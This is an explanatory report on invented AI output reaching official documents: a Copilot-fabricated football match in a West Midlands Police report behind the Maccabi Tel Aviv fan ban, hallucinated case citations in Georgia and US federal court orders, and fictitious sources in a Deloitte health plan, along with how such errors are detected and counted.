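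## Case reports from police, courts and consultancies

On 6 November 2025 the football club Aston Villa played Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham without away supporters. A safety advisory group, which advises the city council on the stadium's safety certificate, had recommended excluding them on the advice of West Midlands Police. In a later report to the group, the force described a match between Maccabi Tel Aviv and West Ham United that had never taken place. The error came from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant.

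Two official accounts let readers follow this case from one document to the next. *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026) gives the preliminary findings of the police inspectorate for England and Wales, based on about 200 documents, 20 interviews and recordings of meetings. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a report by members of Parliament, covers much of the same evidence, as well as what the police told the committee.

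### From a video call to a written report

The police had reason to worry about the match because in early September they received reliable intelligence of high local tension and of calls for people to arm themselves. They still planned to admit away supporters until they looked into the violence around Maccabi Tel Aviv's match against Ajax in Amsterdam a year earlier.

On 1 October an officer discussed that violence with Dutch commanders in a video call that nobody recorded. The officer took notes by hand, turned them into an email and threw the notes away, so the closest surviving record of the call was already a summary. Cooke could not establish exactly what the Dutch commanders had said.

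The force then described Amsterdam to the safety group in a letter of 10 October and a longer report for its meeting on 24 October. The table compares both documents with what Dutch police later told the inspectors.

| Subject | Dutch police, to the inspectors | Letter of 10 October | Report of 24 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch officers deployed | 1,200 | 2,000 | 5,000 |
| People thrown into the water | One Maccabi supporter, apparently thrown in by a pro-Palestinian group | "People were thrown into the river" | Maccabi supporters threw in "innocent members of the public" |
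| Palestinian flags | One pulled down | Maccabi supporters set fire to flags | 500 to 600 supporters tore down flags and committed other offences |
| Muslim communities | No significant disorder outside the city centre, and most Muslim neighbourhoods are elsewhere | Disorder "targeted towards Muslim communities" | 500 to 600 supporters "apparently intentionally targeting Muslim communities" |

The figure of 5,000 officers may have come from a different event. Dutch police said they had mentioned it in the call as the number deployed in Paris for an Israel national team match. The force's own records gave about 2,000 for Amsterdam, so checking the report against those records would have exposed the discrepancy. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, later told MPs that the 5,000 was a "professional assumption".

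The account of the canal incident changed more seriously. The words quoted from the letter don't identify who threw people into the water or who was thrown in. The report added both details but reversed them, making a Maccabi supporter one of the attackers instead of the victim. Official Dutch reports that the force had already assessed gave the correct version.

The Home Affairs Committee says a Copilot search produced some of the claims about Amsterdam in both documents, but it doesn't identify which, so it isn't clear how many of these errors came from Copilot. Cooke blames confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits what one already believes. Both explanations can be true, since people who expect bad behaviour from a group of supporters have little reason to question a search result that describes it.

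The force made a similar mistake about a conversation in Birmingham, apparently without AI. Before the ban, it consulted the Community Security Trust, a national Jewish charity. The charity's representative warned that he didn't speak for the local community and that a ban would be badly received. The force told the safety group that local Jewish groups were concerned about the match. On 1 December an assistant chief constable told MPs that the local Jewish community had been consulted and supported the ban. He later apologised and said he had misspoken. Each retelling was further from what the representative had said, much as models drop qualifications when they rewrite a text.

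### What the invented match did and didn't cause

The safety group first recommended the ban on 16 October, eight days before it considered the report containing the invented West Ham match, so the match can't have caused that recommendation.

Other AI material might have contributed. The letter of 10 October came before the recommendation, and the group's chair had requested it because members wanted a clearer rationale for excluding the supporters. Cooke reviewed the recording of the 16 October meeting and found that the police did not repeat the letter's inaccuracies in their spoken briefing, but he thought the commanders would have had them in mind when deciding what to recommend. Nobody can say whether the commanders would have recommended something else without the inaccuracies.

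The written report mattered for a later decision, on 24 October, when the group met again after the government criticised the ban. The chair called this meeting "a wholly fresh consideration of the issue" and asked for information robust enough to rely on. The ban stayed in place. The false statements could have helped to preserve it, though other evidence also supported the ban.

The IOPC, which investigates serious police misconduct in England and Wales, blurred this order of events in an August 2026 summary, which said that the briefing of 24 October "underpinned the decision to ban Maccabi fans". That could be true of the decision to keep the ban, but not of the original decision, which came before the briefing.

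### The checks inside the force

The force had a unit for validating intelligence, but some of the material in the report never went through it, and the commander responsible for intelligence took no part in preparing the document. The most senior level of the force nevertheless approved the report, and that approval gave its errors the authority of a police intelligence assessment.

The force had asked an outside body, the UK Football Policing Unit, to examine its intelligence and decision-making, but the unit's review came too early to help. It is dated 21 October, two days before the report that mentioned West Ham.

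The safety group had the next chance to catch the errors. The Home Affairs Committee accepts that the group's members wouldn't have wanted to second-guess the police, but points out that the events in Amsterdam were a matter of public record. It concludes that the group failed to challenge the evidence. A published fixture list would have refuted the West Ham claim, but checking the canal incident meant finding and reading a Dutch report.

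Later reviewers often relied on their confidence in other people. The elected police and crime commissioner, whose job includes holding Guildford, the chief constable, to account, read material about Amsterdam and raised no concerns about it in a letter to MPs on 20 November. On 1 December he told them that he was satisfied with Guildford's confidence in the intelligence, though his inquiries were continuing. In the same session he quoted at length from an official Dutch report that contradicted the force's account. Guildford said he had no concern about the integrity of the officer who had spoken to the Dutch police. Neither answer involved checking the claims against a source, which was still necessary because an honest officer can misunderstand a call.

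### How the errors became public

The claims spread beyond the safety group. One officer told the inspectors that the force had based its main media messages on the written report. In a letter to MPs on 21 November, the force also repeated the claim about 500 to 600 supporters targeting Muslim communities.

Two days later, *The Sunday Times* reported that Dutch police did not recognise parts of the force's account. The newspaper had obtained the report and checked it with the people it supposedly described, but this check came 17 days after the match.

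Cooke doesn't record who first noticed that the West Ham match was invented. By 1 December MPs were asking about it, and it took another six weeks to establish where it had come from:

| Date | Guildford's explanation to MPs |
|---|---|
| 1 December 2025 | "Social media scraping", not an AI search |
| 6 January 2026 | A Google search, and the force did not use AI |
| 12 January 2026 | Microsoft Copilot |

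For the second explanation, Guildford referred to a note on the use of AI and said that the force had established what happened. The Home Affairs Committee found that he did not know at the time that Copilot had been used and had not intentionally misled it. But others in the force already knew. The MPs criticised him for not examining the evidence himself after they had asked directly about AI. The truth came out during the inspection, when another member of the force told inspectors that the match was "an AI hallucination".

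The inspectors could trace the invented match to Copilot because someone who knew about the search told them. A record of the search kept with the claim would have shown them the source on the first day. It might also have led someone to check the claim before the report went out, since anyone reading the draft could have seen that the claim came from an AI tool rather than police intelligence.

### Consequences for the police

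In August 2026 the IOPC announced that it was investigating five people. It saw signs of possible gross misconduct by three of them: Guildford, who had by then left the force; a senior officer who led work on the report; and a staff member. The staff member allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of the briefings. The investigators have examined more than 600 pieces of evidence, but the allegations remain unproven, and an investigation doesn't necessarily lead to disciplinary proceedings.

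An ethics panel had questioned the force's use of AI some weeks before the report, according to The Jewish Chronicle. The Home Affairs Committee saw evidence that the use of Copilot in this case was unauthorised. In January 2026 the acting chief constable, Scott Green, suspended the tool "until further notice" and promised training, The Jewish Chronicle reported.

The inspectorate's final report came out in September. According to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026), it recommends that chief constables put strong quality checks around intelligence and risk assessments made with AI, and that the College of Policing update its guidance. It also recommends new guidance under which members of safety groups would declare any use of AI and have a person verify its output.

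With a declaration about AI, readers would know which claims need checking, but not whether anyone had checked them. The declaration also wouldn't have addressed errors that people introduced. If a person misattributed the 5,000 officers, the report could have been wrong about Amsterdam even with an accurate declaration.

### Invented cases in a judge's order

In American state courts, judges often ask the winning side's lawyer to draft the order they will sign. This saves time, but one party's argument can become the court's reasoning with few changes. In *Shahid v. Esaam*, an opinion for the Court of Appeals of Georgia, Watkins (2025) describes what happened when such an order cited cases that don't exist.

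Sufyan Esaam filed for divorce in April 2022. He notified his wife, Nimat Shahid, by publishing a notice, which the law allows only after a diligent attempt to find the other person. The court granted the divorce that July. Shahid had moved to Texas, and in October 2023 she asked the court to reopen the case because her husband had not looked for her properly.

Esaam's lawyer, Diana Lynch, filed a response that cited seven cases, none of which appears to exist. Two of them then appeared in the order rejecting Shahid's request. According to the order, Lynch prepared it, but the appeal court did not determine who or what had put the cases there. The court inferred from the pattern of errors that AI had been used.

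Lynch's response cited those two cases as part of one side's argument, which a reader would expect the other side to dispute. Once the judge signed the order, they became a court's reasons for its decision. Nobody seems to have looked them up before then, although the judge held a hearing.

Shahid's appeal pointed out that the two cases were fictitious. Lynch's reply did not address this, and 11 of its 15 citations were faulty. Seven were to cases that don't exist, including one she used to support a request for her legal fees. A citation lookup would have caught those seven but not the other four, which were to real cases that had nothing to do with the point she was making.

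The appeal court cancelled the order in June 2025, told the lower court to hold a new hearing and fined Lynch $2,500, the most its rules allowed. It did not decide whether Shahid had been right about the notice. Because the false citations were discovered, she got another chance to argue the point, about 20 months after she first asked for one.

### When an objection comes too late

Shahid nearly lost her appeal because she had not provided a transcript of the hearing. Without one, an appeal court normally presumes that the lower court got the facts and the law right, so Esaam's side argued that the findings were beyond review. Watkins held that the two non-existent cases rebutted the presumption because the error was visible in the order itself.

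A subtler error, such as misdescribing two real cases, might not have helped her, because she would have had to show that the mistake was plain and harmful before the court would set the presumption aside. Under the rule, a signed order effectively counts as checked unless someone can prove otherwise from the surviving documents.

An error can also last because no one objects to it in time. In *Trial Court's Order Contained Hallucinated Mistake*, Berman points to a ruling he had written about in March 2026, in which a litigant forfeited the claim that a court had relied on fictional cases, losing the right to raise it by not doing so at the proper time. The forfeiture rule gives the first judge a chance to correct a mistake and stops people from holding an objection back in case they lose.

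Whether an invented case can still get an order overturned may depend on when somebody looks it up. A party with a careful lawyer will probably check the citations before the deadline for challenging the order. Someone without a lawyer may assume that a judge's order cites real law, and find out too late. An office can correct a wrong figure in a spreadsheet at any time, even if the money has already gone, but a court order can stand even when everyone agrees that a citation in it is false. The order may also deserve to stand if real law supports the same result.

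On 10 June 2026, in *Henry County Schools v. Grant*, Georgia's Court of Appeals criticised another order that a lawyer had drafted and a judge had signed. As Berman quotes it, the court found that the order relied on at least one hallucinated case, misquoted others and ignored binding Georgia precedent. It also applied federal law to a state procedure and confused constitutional claims with employment discrimination. The court called it "regrettable" that the trial judge had noticed none of this.

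The order contained at least five kinds of error, and the invented case was probably the easiest to find. Looking up each case would have exposed it in minutes, but finding the missing precedent could have meant redoing the research.

A month earlier, in *Payne v. State*, Georgia's Supreme Court punished a lawyer who had prepared an order citing hallucinated cases, and sent the matter back for the trial court to issue a new order without them. That remedy is narrower than the new hearing in Shahid's case. Deleting a false citation is enough if the judge would have reached the same conclusion without it, but if the judge relied on the invented case, the conclusion is a derived error that remains unless the judge reconsiders it.

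### Orders that skipped review

Two federal judges, Henry Wingate in Mississippi and Julien Neals in New Jersey, issued faulty orders in 2025. In letters that Senator Chuck Grassley published that October, both said their orders had gone out before the usual review. In Georgia, by contrast, a judge received the drafts and signed them without catching the errors.

In Wingate's court, a law clerk used the AI search tool Perplexity to help draft an order that temporarily blocked a state law on diversity programmes in education. The order named people who weren't parties to the case and misquoted the law. In Neals's court, an intern used ChatGPT for research on a shareholder lawsuit, and the opinion contained false quotations and misstated the results of earlier cases. Lawyers in the two cases pointed out the errors, and the judges withdrew the documents.

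In response, Judge Wingate now requires a second law clerk to review every draft independently, and staff must print and attach the cited cases. Judge Neals had already prohibited staff from using AI for legal research and drafting, but only verbally, and has now put the rule in writing.

Wingate's change is the more direct check because nobody can print a case that doesn't exist, so even a hurried reviewer would catch an invented citation. It also gives the judge the real text, although someone still has to read it to notice a false quotation. Neals's written rule removes one source of error if staff follow it, but the intern had broken the unwritten version. Neither measure would work if a draft again went out before anyone reviewed it. Preventing that requires a filing system that blocks an order until the review is complete.

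### Invented sources in consultants' work

Consultants' reports can have fewer hostile readers than court papers do. In May 2025 the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador published a health workforce plan, for which it had paid Deloitte about C$1.6 million. That November *The Independent*, a local news outlet, reported that the plan cited at least four research papers that don't exist. Deloitte said it had used AI for a small number of citations and that it stood by its recommendations.

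The government had accepted and published the plan, so the false citations had passed both the firm's checks and the client's. It is much less clear that anyone made a staffing decision because of them. A recommendation can be sound even if the paper cited for it doesn't exist, but readers can't use that citation to check it. Correcting the references doesn't show that the recommendation is sound either. If the consultants wrote it before looking for support, they need to say what evidence they originally based it on.

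### Which errors come to light

These cases are public because somebody caught the error, usually someone with an unusual reason to look. Shahid wanted to overturn an order against her. *The Sunday Times* was investigating a decision that the prime minister had criticised. The false diabetes diagnosis in London was discovered because the patient knew he wasn't diabetic. A routine credit memo has no opposing party looking for errors, and its readers usually want to make the decision and move on.

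Counts of court cases have the same limitation. The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on material invented by AI. It had more than 500 entries by November 2025. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson's larger count isn't directly comparable, because it covers filings, and one decision can deal with several.

Charlotin's rule for inclusion makes each entry fairly reliable, because a judge has considered the matter. But the database, like the count of filings, omits an unknown number of false citations, including any that a judge adopted in an order nobody appealed. The rise in entries over time is also hard to interpret, because lawyers now use AI more, and judges and opponents now know to look for invented cases.

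The kinds of error in these collections are probably even less representative than the numbers. A reader can prove that a case or paper is invented by searching for it and finding nothing, and the result is embarrassing enough to report. Proving that a revenue figure is wrong requires the accounts. Even then, €8.4m in place of €4.8m looks like an ordinary typing mistake, so nobody may ask whether a model made it.

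Public case reports very probably overstate how common invented references are relative to wrong figures. Suppose that professional documents contain 1,000 of each error from language models. If readers discover and publicise 20% of the invented references but only 1% of the wrong figures (both percentages are hypothetical), the public record will contain 200 invented references and ten wrong figures. Someone who studied only that record would conclude that models invent references 20 times as often as they get figures wrong, although the two errors are equally common.

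Cooke listed eight inaccurate statements in the report of 24 October 2025. The one about the West Ham match became the best known because it was certainly false, easy to explain and traceable to AI. The statement about the canal was much more relevant to whether to admit the supporters, because it accused them of violence against the public. Checking it required Dutch official reports and interviews with Dutch police, and its origin is still uncertain. The inspectorate would have had no reason to check it so thoroughly without a national controversy.
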